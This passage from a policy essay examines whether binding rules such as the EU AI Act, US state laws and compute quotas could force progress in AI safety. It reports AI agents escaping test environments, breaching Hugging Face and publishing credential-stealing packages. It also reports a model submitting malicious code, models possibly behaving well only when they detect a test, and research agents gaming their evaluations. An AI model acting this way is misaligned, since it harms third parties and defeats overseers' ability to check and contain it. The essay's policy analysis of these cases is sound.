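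Kleit (1988), in *Enforcing Time Inconsistent Government Regulations*, asks why firms in this position ever invest. By strict logic, a firm should do nothing and the government should then relax the standard to avoid an expensive failure. Yet carmakers did install pollution controls. Kleit's answer is that firms cannot count on relief. The legislators who oversee an agency are often the ones who wanted its rules, so the agency prefers to enforce them, and the president may be too weak or busy to intervene. In the final round of Kleit's model, a firm makes this share (k) of the ideal early investment:

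k = (1 − p)(a + b) ÷ (a + b(1 − p))

Here p is the chance of relief, a measures the cost of improving a product early, and b measures the cost of doing it in a last-minute rush. If b is three times a and the chance of relief is 50%, k is 0.5 × 4 ÷ 2.5, or 80%. If the chance of relief is 90%, k falls to 31%. Moderate doubt about a deadline therefore weakens the incentive only moderately, while near-certainty of relief removes most of it. The airbag mandate, with its moving deadline, was closer to the case of near-certain relief.

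Relief also affects later rules, because once a president has granted it, firms expect it again and invest less. In 2026 the EPA proposed to delay its newest limits on smog- and soot-forming pollution from cars. CALSTART, an industry group, warned in *EPA Proposal To Delay Vehicle Emissions Standards Increases Regulatory Uncertainty* that the delay would make regulation less predictable. The California Attorney General's *Multi-State Comment on Revision of Tier 4 Standards* disputes the EPA's argument that feasibility and changed circumstances justify the delay.

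### Rivalry, permits and fixed penalties

Competition can weaken hold-up. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a government that announces a standard, then revises it in light of firms' research. A firm that succeeds will face a stricter standard, but so will its competitors, who may find it harder to meet. The table shows how much of the greatest possible gain in social welfare the government achieves in the one numerical case Puller worked out.

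| | Government commits to the standard | Government can revise the standard |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 98% | 83% |
| Two competing firms | 100% | 99% |

A single firm does no research if the government can revise the standard. Each of two competing firms does nearly as much as it would under a fixed standard, because it fears that the other will succeed and raise its costs. Competition has this effect only if firms can keep most of what they discover to themselves. When four-fifths of one firm's improvement spills over to the other, neither does any research. The American carmakers' agreement to share pollution-control patents would have had a similar effect.

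Puller warns that the results depend on the formulas chosen. They probably also understate the danger for technology forcing, because in this case a fairly strict standard is worthwhile even if nobody invents anything. That is why the government still achieves 83% of the gain. In the worked example above, by contrast, a mandate that brings no extra innovation loses 203.

Rivalry can also distort the rule itself. In 1991 the oil company Unocal showed California regulators that refiners could make cleaner gasoline relatively cheaply, but did not mention that it had applied for a patent. The state adopted a standard that overlapped with the patent, and courts later let Unocal collect 5.75 cents a gallon from infringing refiners.

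Governments can create rivalry where there is too little. Gersbach and Glazer show in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems* that an emissions tax may not prevent hold-up, since the government may still back down if no firm has invested. Tradable permits can prevent it, because a firm that refuses to invest has to buy permits, possibly from a competitor that did invest. Each firm therefore does better by cutting its own emissions, and if all of them do, there may be no trade in permits even though the system is working. Breitscheidel and Gersbach propose taxing a firm that has not invested and giving the money to a competitor that has. In their model, this can get both firms to invest if they compete by choosing how much to produce, but only one if they compete on price.

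A penalty fixed in advance works even in an industry with one firm, as long as it is more believable than the EPA's power to shut down carmakers. Suppose the law in the worked example sets a fine of 60 a year, equal to the harm. If the firm cannot comply for less than 60, it pays the fine and stays open, so the government has less reason to grant a delay. The firm still has a reason to do research, because getting its compliance cost down to 40 would save it 20 a year.

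The drawback is that firms would pay the fine in the early years instead of complying. If the cost of complying falls mainly because firms learn from practice, it may then never fall below the fine. A higher fine would push more firms to comply early, but it would also make the government more tempted to grant a delay. Legislators can also change the fine, as Congress did in 2025 when it cut the fuel-economy fines for carmakers to zero.

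## The EU AI Act and duties tied to the state of the art

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, ties many of its duties to the state of the art, the level of technical practice against which regulators judge a company's measures. It does this because nobody has a measure of AI safety comparable to the agreed way of measuring exhaust that let Congress limit a car to 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile. Duties tied to the state of the art can become stricter as methods improve, without a new law. But the state of the art depends largely on what AI companies choose to develop, so they may be able to hold it back.

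### What the clauses require

The Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it helps make sensitive decisions, such as whom to hire, or is a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Separate duties apply to developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models.

| Clause | What it covers | What companies must do | Follows or forces technology |
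|---|---|---|---|
| Article 8 | High-risk systems | Meet the Act's requirements, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art" | Mostly follows |
| Article 9 | High-risk systems | Reduce risks by design as far as technically feasible, and leave only acceptable risk | Could force |
| Article 50 | Systems that generate content | Mark the output as well as is technically feasible, given the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art | Mostly follows |
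| Article 55 | Models with systemic risk | Test with tools that reflect the state of the art, and assess and mitigate systemic risks | Could force |

Because Article 8 refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, a company can comply while staying some way behind the leaders. A method that one laboratory demonstrated last month does not yet qualify.

Article 9 is stricter. A company must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, with no mention of cost, and then add controls for the risks it cannot eliminate. The remaining risk must be acceptable. If no existing method can make it acceptable, the company may not sell the system until someone finds one, which makes the rule technology-forcing. In most cases, however, the company judges what is acceptable. Of the sensitive uses the Act lists, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may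 need an outside assessor.

Article 55 has a similar gap because it does not specify how much systemic risk may remain after mitigation. But its duty to mitigate these risks has no exception for measures that are infeasible or expensive, so a developer could not excuse a serious risk by showing that nobody knows how to reduce it.

A ban added by the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has the most demanding wording. Companies may not sell a system that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate safeguards. These must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company therefore cannot defend a failing filter by showing that its competitors' filters fail too. Even so, the ban requires little invention, since companies already know how to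 filter requests and train models to refuse them.

### How companies mark AI-generated content

Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them. The marks must be effective, reliable, robust to changes in the content and interoperable, so that different companies' tools work together. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, sets out a voluntary way to comply. Companies that do not sign it must show that their own methods are adequate.

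The experts concluded that no single technique could meet all four requirements for most content that people can share online. Signatories must therefore use at least two techniques for images, audio and video. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that if one mark fails, another may survive.

The first mark is signed metadata, a note inside the file that identifies the content as AI-generated. The company's software adds a digital signature, which lets anyone check whether the note has changed. But a screenshot creates a new file without the note, and many websites remove metadata when people upload pictures.

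The second is an invisible watermark in the content itself. In an image, it consists of tiny changes spread across the picture, so it can often survive a screenshot or cropping. A determined person can still remove many watermarks by having another AI model redraw the image.

Text is harder to watermark because it offers fewer places to hide a signal. One common method works through word choice. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two random halves, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from one of them. A detector with the key then counts the tokens from the favored halves:

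z = (favored tokens − n/2) ÷ (√n/2)

Here n is the number of tokens, and z measures how far the count exceeds what chance would produce. If 65% of 200 tokens come from the favored halves, z is (130 − 100) ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Only about one in 90,000 unmarked passages would score that high. With 50 tokens and the same 65%, z is 2.1, and about one in 60 unmarked passages would score at least that high. Rewording the 200-token passage would also lower z to 2.1 if it cut the favored share to 57.5%.

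The marking code reflects these limits. Signatories must watermark ordinary text longer than 200 tokens, but they may restrict the detector to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, while the detector's results remain unreliable. Plain text needs only this mark because it cannot carry metadata.

### Does the marking duty force better technology?

The marking code mostly requires companies to combine existing tools. It encourages but does not require them to fund research into better ones. A company could skip the second mark if it invented a single technique that works at least as well as two, which gives it some reason to innovate. But proof that a much more robust watermark works could also lead regulators to hold the company to a higher standard.

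The lack of an agreed test is a larger weakness. Signatories must test whether their marks survive ordinary changes, such as compression and cropping, and deliberate attacks. However, the code sets no maximum error rate, and companies use their own benchmarks until recognized ones exist. A court objected to the American airbag rule partly because two laboratories could test the same car and get different results. Under the code, results could also differ because companies can choose different tests.

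It is too early to tell how much the duty has changed what companies build. The duty took effect on August 2, 2026, and systems already on sale had until December 2 to comply. About 190 organizations had signed the marking code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, but signing does not show how well a company's marks work. The main tools are also older than the Act. An industry group published a standard for signed metadata in 2022, and Google introduced the SynthID image watermark in 2023.

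The duty is more likely to have affected how widely companies use these tools and whether outsiders can check the results. Signatories must offer detectors, free of charge in most cases, and must make those detectors work together by February 2, 2027, for example through a shared service. Companies might not have done this voluntarily, because none gains much by helping the public identify a competitor's images.

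Text watermarks may provide the clearest evidence. By 2024 OpenAI had developed one but not released it, partly because many users said they would use ChatGPT less if it had one. If companies now watermark text because all their competitors have to, the mandate will have solved the same problem as in 1970, when buyers would not choose to pay for clean cars.

In practice, some content will go unmarked despite the duty. Anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may be able to switch off its watermark. For open-source models, signatories only need to note in the documentation that users should not remove metadata marks.

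### Can one developer raise the standard for others?

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which is also voluntary, sets out the details for the most advanced models. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. This is more demanding than "generally acknowledged", because a method can be at the forefront before most companies use it.

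Signatories must write a plan for managing systemic risks and keep it "at least state-of-the-art". They must review the plan at least once a year after the model's release, and sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think it has become inadequate. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model at another company can count as reasonable grounds.

If one developer showed that a new filter blocks far more requests for weapons information at little cost, other signatories would have to consider at their next review whether their own plans were still state of the art. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, could ask why they had not adopted the filter. A competitor that had called such filters too expensive would find that harder to argue now that Anthropic has made its own filters much cheaper to run.

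However, the safety code does not guarantee that developers will adopt better methods. A developer may use a less advanced method if that method is enough to conclusively rule out the risk. Better methods merit "consideration for wider adoption", which is weaker than a duty to adopt them. The AI Office receives each signatory's full plan, but confidentiality rules limit what it can tell competitors, so it could know of a better method and still be unable to explain it to the companies that need it.

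Sharing methods would solve this problem, and the safety code encourages it. But sharing could also weaken the incentive to invent methods, as in Puller's model of competing firms. The effect would probably be smaller than in the model, because AI developers have other reasons to work on safety, such as avoiding a scandal.

The safety code comes closest to technology forcing in its rules on future models. Developers must define levels of risk, estimate when their models will exceed the highest level reached so far, and describe the safeguards they would need at each level, so they may commit to safeguards that don't exist yet. If a new model's risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the risk again. But developers define acceptable risk themselves and can revise the definition if they explain the change. NHTSA had similar freedom over the airbag deadline, and companies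 learned to expect delays.

### Late standards and postponed duties

For high-risk systems, companies were supposed to find the practical details in harmonized standards, technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. If a company follows one, regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity, and neither code of practice provides it.

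The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but they were late. Many governments were also slow to appoint the authorities that would enforce the Act. In July 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products. According to the amending regulation, keeping the original date could have significantly increased costs. These are the main dates now in force.

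| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, and marking by new systems |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking by systems already on sale in August, and the ban on systems that make sexual images without consent |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties on listed high-risk uses, such as hiring (originally August 2, 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties on high-risk systems in regulated products (originally August 2, 2027) |

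Companies could have tried to comply without the standards, but each would have had to work out for itself what the Act's general wording meant. The delay was therefore reasonable for small firms without large legal departments. But companies also supply many of the experts who write the standards, and they have now seen that late standards can postpone their duties under the Act. This gives them less reason to hurry, even if none of them delays the work deliberately.

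The Commission had proposed starting the duties once it found that the standards and other support were ready, or on the new dates at the latest. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This was probably wise, since another delay now requires another law, as it did for American car emissions.

The postponement also lets more systems avoid the duties. If a company sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system afterward without meeting the requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. American power companies kept old plants running under a similar exemption. AI companies update their products more often, which should limit the problem, but some may delay a safety improvement that would count as a significant change.

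Standards can also cause a duty that is supposed to rise with technology to fall behind it. They take years to write, and a company that follows a published standard keeps its presumption of conformity even after a better method appears. The EU would have to revise the standards regularly to prevent this.

### Who decides what the state of the art is?

Supporters of the flexible wording can point out that AI safety methods change quickly. A law that named the best filter of 2024 would already be out of date, and one that set a numerical limit might reward companies for doing well on a poor test. A duty tied to the state of the art lets regulators expect more as soon as one developer or university shows that more is possible.

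Critics can answer that the companies control most of the evidence. They run many of the tests, decide how much risk is acceptable and help write the standards. If they all neglect a problem, the state of the art may hardly advance. American carmakers' patent-sharing agreement may have had that effect. AI companies could produce it without an agreement if each put its researchers on more profitable work.

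The critics are closer to the truth about Articles 8 and 50, which count a method only once it is generally acknowledged. The safety code's definition gives regulators more room because it includes research that companies have not yet adopted. But the AI Office needs enough experts to recognize better methods and challenge companies that ignore them. In June 2026, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The experts who led the drafting of the safety code had recommended 100, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They also wanted the code updated regularly, for example every two years. The AI Office can now also consult a panel of 60 independent scientists, which partly makes up for its small staff.

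### The first enforcement cases

On August 2, 2026, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. By early September it had asked selected developers for information on cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

The first serious test concerns AI agents that broke out of testing environments. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but that the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests to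 leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc (2026) summarizes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. A spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

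The Commission would first have to show that the Act applies, since it exempts research and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers these tests. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (2026) explains that the Hugging Face case is difficult because the model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release, while the Act essentially covers models on the EU market. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way.

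The duty to report incidents is also unclear. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The Commission's non-binding guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. In May, its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report that incident. If companies can leave out such incidents, regulators will find it harder to tell whether current safeguards work.

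If the Act does apply, the Commission will have to decide how well a developer must contain a model during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that they followed the best practice of the time. An American court rejected a similar defense in 1932, when it held tugboat owners liable for not carrying radios that few other owners carried. The Commission could take the same view, because Article 55 requires developers to mitigate systemic risks and does not excuse them for matching their competitors. Two leading developers had breaches of the same kind, which suggests that common practice was inadequate.

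## Whether binding rules would redirect frontier developers' research

If the European Commission penalizes OpenAI or Anthropic over their escaped agents, both companies may move researchers to work on containing agents. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether they had, because frontier developers disclose little about how much safety research they do.

### What developers spend on safety now

There is no reliable dollar figure for developers' spending on safety research, so most estimates count computing power, staff or publications. The most direct estimate is in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026). According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20 went to safety research. For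 research and development that relied on AI, the share was about 12%.

Anthropic considers these estimates conservative because they leave out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power used to run its safety classifiers. Safety research also usually needs less computation than training a frontier model, so its share of computing power could be smaller than its share of the total effort. But the figures cover only one week at one company, which decided itself what to count as safety.

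R&D World, a trade publication, puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026. If safety took 6% of that, it received about $580 million. This is a rough estimate because the budget also covers salaries, which may be split differently between safety and other work. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* describes growth fast enough that safety's share of compute spending could halve in a year while the amount spent on it doubled. A law that set a fixed minimum amount could therefore stop having any effect within months.

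Estimates based on staff are weaker. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly counted safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the result as about 373 people out of more than 11,000, or 3.4%. The total includes about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, and nobody has defined what counts as a safety job. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in the whole field. Either the four companies employ most of them, or the two counts use different definitions of safety work.

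*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used an AI model to classify 378 publications from their titles. It found that the share about safety had fallen at Anthropic, risen at OpenAI, and risen slightly at Google DeepMind. The fall at Anthropic is surprising given its reputation, but the company may just be publishing more about its products, since the method counts a product announcement the same as a major paper.

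These measures cannot show whether a law changed anything. Jaffe and Palmer could study pollution rules because they had years of comparable data on research spending. On AI safety, however, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that only five of nine companies completed a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of 30 AI agents.

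### What US states require

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI safety, but three states have. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that their laws share four main duties. Developers must write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models for dangerous capabilities, and take measures against catastrophic harm.

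California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). Drafts of both bills required outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement, so developers only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Illinois kept the requirement in SB 315, under which large developers must undergo yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

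CSIS found that stricter bills failed, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did became law. The state laws are therefore mostly technology-following. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate for the risks. Developers have to take precautions, but the laws don't limit how much risk may remain. If safety research fails to grow under these laws, that will be weak evidence about whether a stricter mandate would work.

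The laws could have some effect by making it harder for companies to ignore their own promises. ARI reports that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years. But a company that expects regulators to hold it to its published framework may promise less.

Illinois's rules come closest to technology forcing, though the technology they would force is auditing. ARI notes that no independent private market for checking AI safety exists yet. Developers will need independent auditors by 2028, which gives auditing firms a reason to develop their methods now.

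### The release restrictions of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was considering an order under which such models would reach the public only after "they've been proven safe", but there was no clear standard for proving safety. The order issued in June only set up a voluntary program to give the government early access to models.

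That same month, however, the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. It also asked OpenAI to temporarily withhold GPT-5.6. ARI calls this a de facto licensing scheme.

The documented responses are mostly political. The three leading developers have each published a plan for a federal law, and The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they also plan to create their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, only weeks after the government's request. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published figures showing whether it moved researchers or computing power to safeguards because of the restrictions.

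The restrictions may have had little effect on research. A carmaker in 1970 knew it had to reach 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons per mile, but a developer that does not know what would satisfy the government may do better to negotiate with officials than to start a research program.

### Why a mandate might redirect research

Some parts of AI safety do have measurable targets, and research on them can move quickly. In work at Anthropic, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to fix ten known problems in small open models. The problems included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each one, five agents read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, and used the result to choose their next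 attempt. Each test score showed how much of the gap to a perfect result they had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

If a model improved from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the agents had closed 75% of the gap. They worked on three to five tests at once, and the overall score was zero if any test showed no improvement. A separate check rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable.

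The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Human researchers had also proposed ideas for seven of the problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison was tilted toward the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing the results, while the 28 researchers could not. The agents also had about 150 attempts, and the best of many noisy results tends to look better than it is. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour in AI usage fees, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher.

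A mandate could make companies do more safety research, but a badly designed one could waste the effort. When agents optimized for a single test, their improvements did not carry over to other situations, so a law that named one benchmark might achieve little. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for example by creating training data that imitated the test, and companies under a legal deadline would also be tempted to cheat.

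Several methods are also becoming cheaper. In the same study, an agent trained an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its scores on the ten problems close to those of the released model. The agent used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than developers of open models have typically used for this stage. Anthropic's misuse classifiers have become far cheaper to run.

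These savings came without a mandate, which weakens the case for one, but they also weaken the objection that companies cannot afford to comply. As with Ford's seat belts, some companies may not adopt even a cheap method unless they have to.

Competition gives developers another reason not to adopt expensive safety methods on their own. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's stock-market filing as a statement that it will not slow development unless the whole industry does. This fits Leike's view that competing companies cannot afford such methods unless a rule binds them all.

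A voluntary measure may reduce a dangerous capability only partly. The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some capability for safety by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data for its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The new model was still far better at hacking than the previous one, which had scored 33%.

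A technology standard requiring developers to remove such data would have changed nothing, since Moonshot had already removed it. A performance standard capping the score at 33% would have required a much better method or a delay. It would also have been a case of technology forcing, because users can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters.

### The lack of an agreed measure

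Most of what people want from AI safety is harder to measure than performance on a hacking test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that frontier model developers rarely report results on tests of responsible AI. Improving one quality can make another worse, such as when a safer model becomes less accurate, and there is no agreed way to weigh one quality against another.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives each company an overall grade. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*, the grades average seven experts' opinions, which are based on public material and companies' own answers. A regulator could hardly fine a company on that basis. The French developer Mistral came last, although Europe has the strictest law. Its ranking is weak evidence against the AI Act, because the experts considered nothing published after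 June 3, two months before enforcement began, and the act also covers American models sold in Europe.

Even a good test loses value if a model can recognize it, much as Volkswagen's cars recognized the emissions test. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes replaying the scenario with newer Claude models, which attacked less often but mentioned being in a test more often. The newer models may be safer, or they may behave well mainly when they detect a test. Unlike Volkswagen's defeat device, which engineers wrote deliberately, a model's ability to recognize tests may develop without anyone at the company intending it.

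METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found a related weakness in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If a law had required Anthropic to show that the risk was low, the company could have submitted the same report, but the regulator could not have relied on the same methods for a more capable model.

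When regulators cannot measure a result, companies may spend their compliance money on documents. Frameworks, risk reports and incident reports all take skilled staff to write, and the people who understand the risks best are often safety researchers. No good figures exist on how much of their time this takes. Some of the work is useful, since a company has to investigate a risk before it can describe it. But companies can also comply without solving the main problem, as the smelters did under OSHA's lead rule.

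The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could help if it produced common tests. CFC producers cooperated similarly when they tested their substitutes for toxicity. However, the AI companies might choose tests they already pass.

### Requiring effort instead of results

A government that cannot measure safety could instead require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to it. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI development.

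Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, explain how verification could work. Each company would keep a database of everything its chips did, including the hours used and the purpose, and auditors would check it. They argue that the basic version would be too easy to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to evade them. That would be enough to verify a large change, such as their example of cutting capability research from 66% of computing power to 20%. It would be much less useful for checking whether safety research had risen from 6% to 10%.

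Companies could also relabel work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer and easier to sell, so a developer could count much of its ordinary product research as safety research. Anthropic left such mixed work out of its own estimate, but a quota would give companies a reason to include it.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, doing extra safety research with computing power taken from customers, most of it early, lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan also finds that a developer loses little by committing to a share for safety before anyone knows which safety methods will work, unless the safety research also speeds up capabilities.

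That result supports acting early, but the model assumes that more computing power produces knowledge that makes AI safer. Money and a guaranteed market did not solve the technical problems of cellulosic fuel, and more computing power may likewise fail to solve those of AI safety. A quota would move chips to projects that companies call safety research, but it is less clear that those projects would make models safer, and the quota itself would give companies little reason to make sure they did.

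### When a weak rule reduces safety

A rule can also backfire if it applies only to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for instance for hospitals. The developer brings the system to safety level d, and the specialist then raises it to a final level s. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. If they share it equally, the simplest version of the model gives:

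developer's profit = s/2 − d²

specialist's profit = s/2 − (s − d)²

Because of the squares, each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the final level is 0.50. The table applies the formulas to different minimum levels.

| Legal minimum | Developer's level | Final level | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
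| Specialist 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Specialist 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Developer 0.50, specialist 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.38 for the specialist lowers the final safety level by about a quarter, even though the product already exceeded that minimum before the rule. The developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.38, so it can stop investing in safety and leave all the work to the specialist, who still makes a small profit and so stays in business. With equal revenue shares, this happens for any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50.

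A stricter safety minimum for the specialist raises safety but takes away the specialist's profit. When both companies face suitable minimums, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without regulation. Each company wants to promise the other that it will invest more, but neither can trust the other's promise unless the law enforces it.

The result assumes that customers pay for safety. If they did not, the developer would not invest in it even without a rule, so a rule could not reduce that investment. The model therefore poorly fits harms that fall mostly on outsiders, as car exhaust did. The result also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly, and that the specialist can make up for whatever the developer leaves out. A hospital software company, however, could not retrain a frontier model. The model also treats costs as fixed, so it cannot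 show whether a rule leads to cheaper methods.

Regulation is therefore most likely to backfire where customers care about safety and a specialist can supply it, as with the accuracy of a medical tool. A law that regulates only particular uses of AI could have this problem. It is less likely with the three state laws, which place their duties on frontier developers, and with the AI Act, which covers both developers and specialists.

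### Which problems a mandate could force developers to solve

A mandate is most promising where outsiders can check the result and researchers already have at least a partial method.

| Safety problem | Can outsiders check the result? | Is there a method? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to help with weapons or hacking | Mostly, by trying to get past the safeguards | Yes, classifiers and training |
| Specific failures such as sycophancy | Partly, with varied and secret tests | Yes, further training |
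| Keeping agents inside test environments | Yes, though perhaps only after an escape | Yes, computer security |
| Removing hacking skills from downloadable models | Yes, with hacking tests | Only a weak one |
| Showing that a model has no harmful aims it could hide during tests | No | No reliable one |
| Checking AI work that people cannot judge | No | No reliable one |

The first three problems resemble car emissions in 1970, when the basic chemistry worked but companies had not made it durable or cheap. A strict standard with a fixed date could plausibly improve the methods and would probably get more developers to use them. Regulators would need to change the tests often, since both companies and models can learn to pass a fixed test.

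Requiring developers to remove hacking skills from downloadable models is riskier. The regulator could set a clear limit, as Congress did for cellulosic fuel, but nobody has shown how to meet it without making the model worse at legitimate work such as finding and repairing software flaws. If nobody found a way, developers would have to stop releasing such models or persuade the government to relax the limit.

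For the last two problems, lawmakers could not even describe compliance in a way that an inspector could check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their ten failures partly to avoid problems of this kind. They cite a warning that AI agents could be dangerous as researchers on tasks where human judgment is flawed, because people would miss the agents' mistakes. Similarly, a company under a mandate could sincerely believe it had succeeded and be wrong.

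Lawmakers could still ban the release of a model until its developer proved that it had no hidden harmful aims. The ban might protect the public and would give developers a strong reason to look for proof. But if officials could not recognize a valid proof, the ban would reward the company with the most persuasive argument. NHTSA needed a crash-test dummy for its airbag rule, and these two problems still lack an equivalent.

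## Proposals for ordering AI safety research and regulation

Because regulators cannot yet test for some of the worst AI risks, most proposals for AI laws work in stages. They differ in what happens first, what triggers the next stage, and who can delay it.

| Proposal | First step | What leads to the next step | Who can delay it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Tax credits, purchasing preferences and prizes | Better methods and political support for mandates | Legislators, by doing nothing |
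| Disclosure | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | Clear evidence of danger | Legislators, by doing nothing |
| Small research models | Voluntary release for a year | The second year starts | Developers, by up to three months per model |
| Adequate safety practices | Government standards and examinations | A scheduled review | The regulator |
| Audits before release | Outside tests of each model | A model fails | The government, by declining to block it |
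| Amodei's November plan | Risk assessment before training | A model reaches a capability threshold | Whoever sets the threshold |

### Rewards and disclosure first

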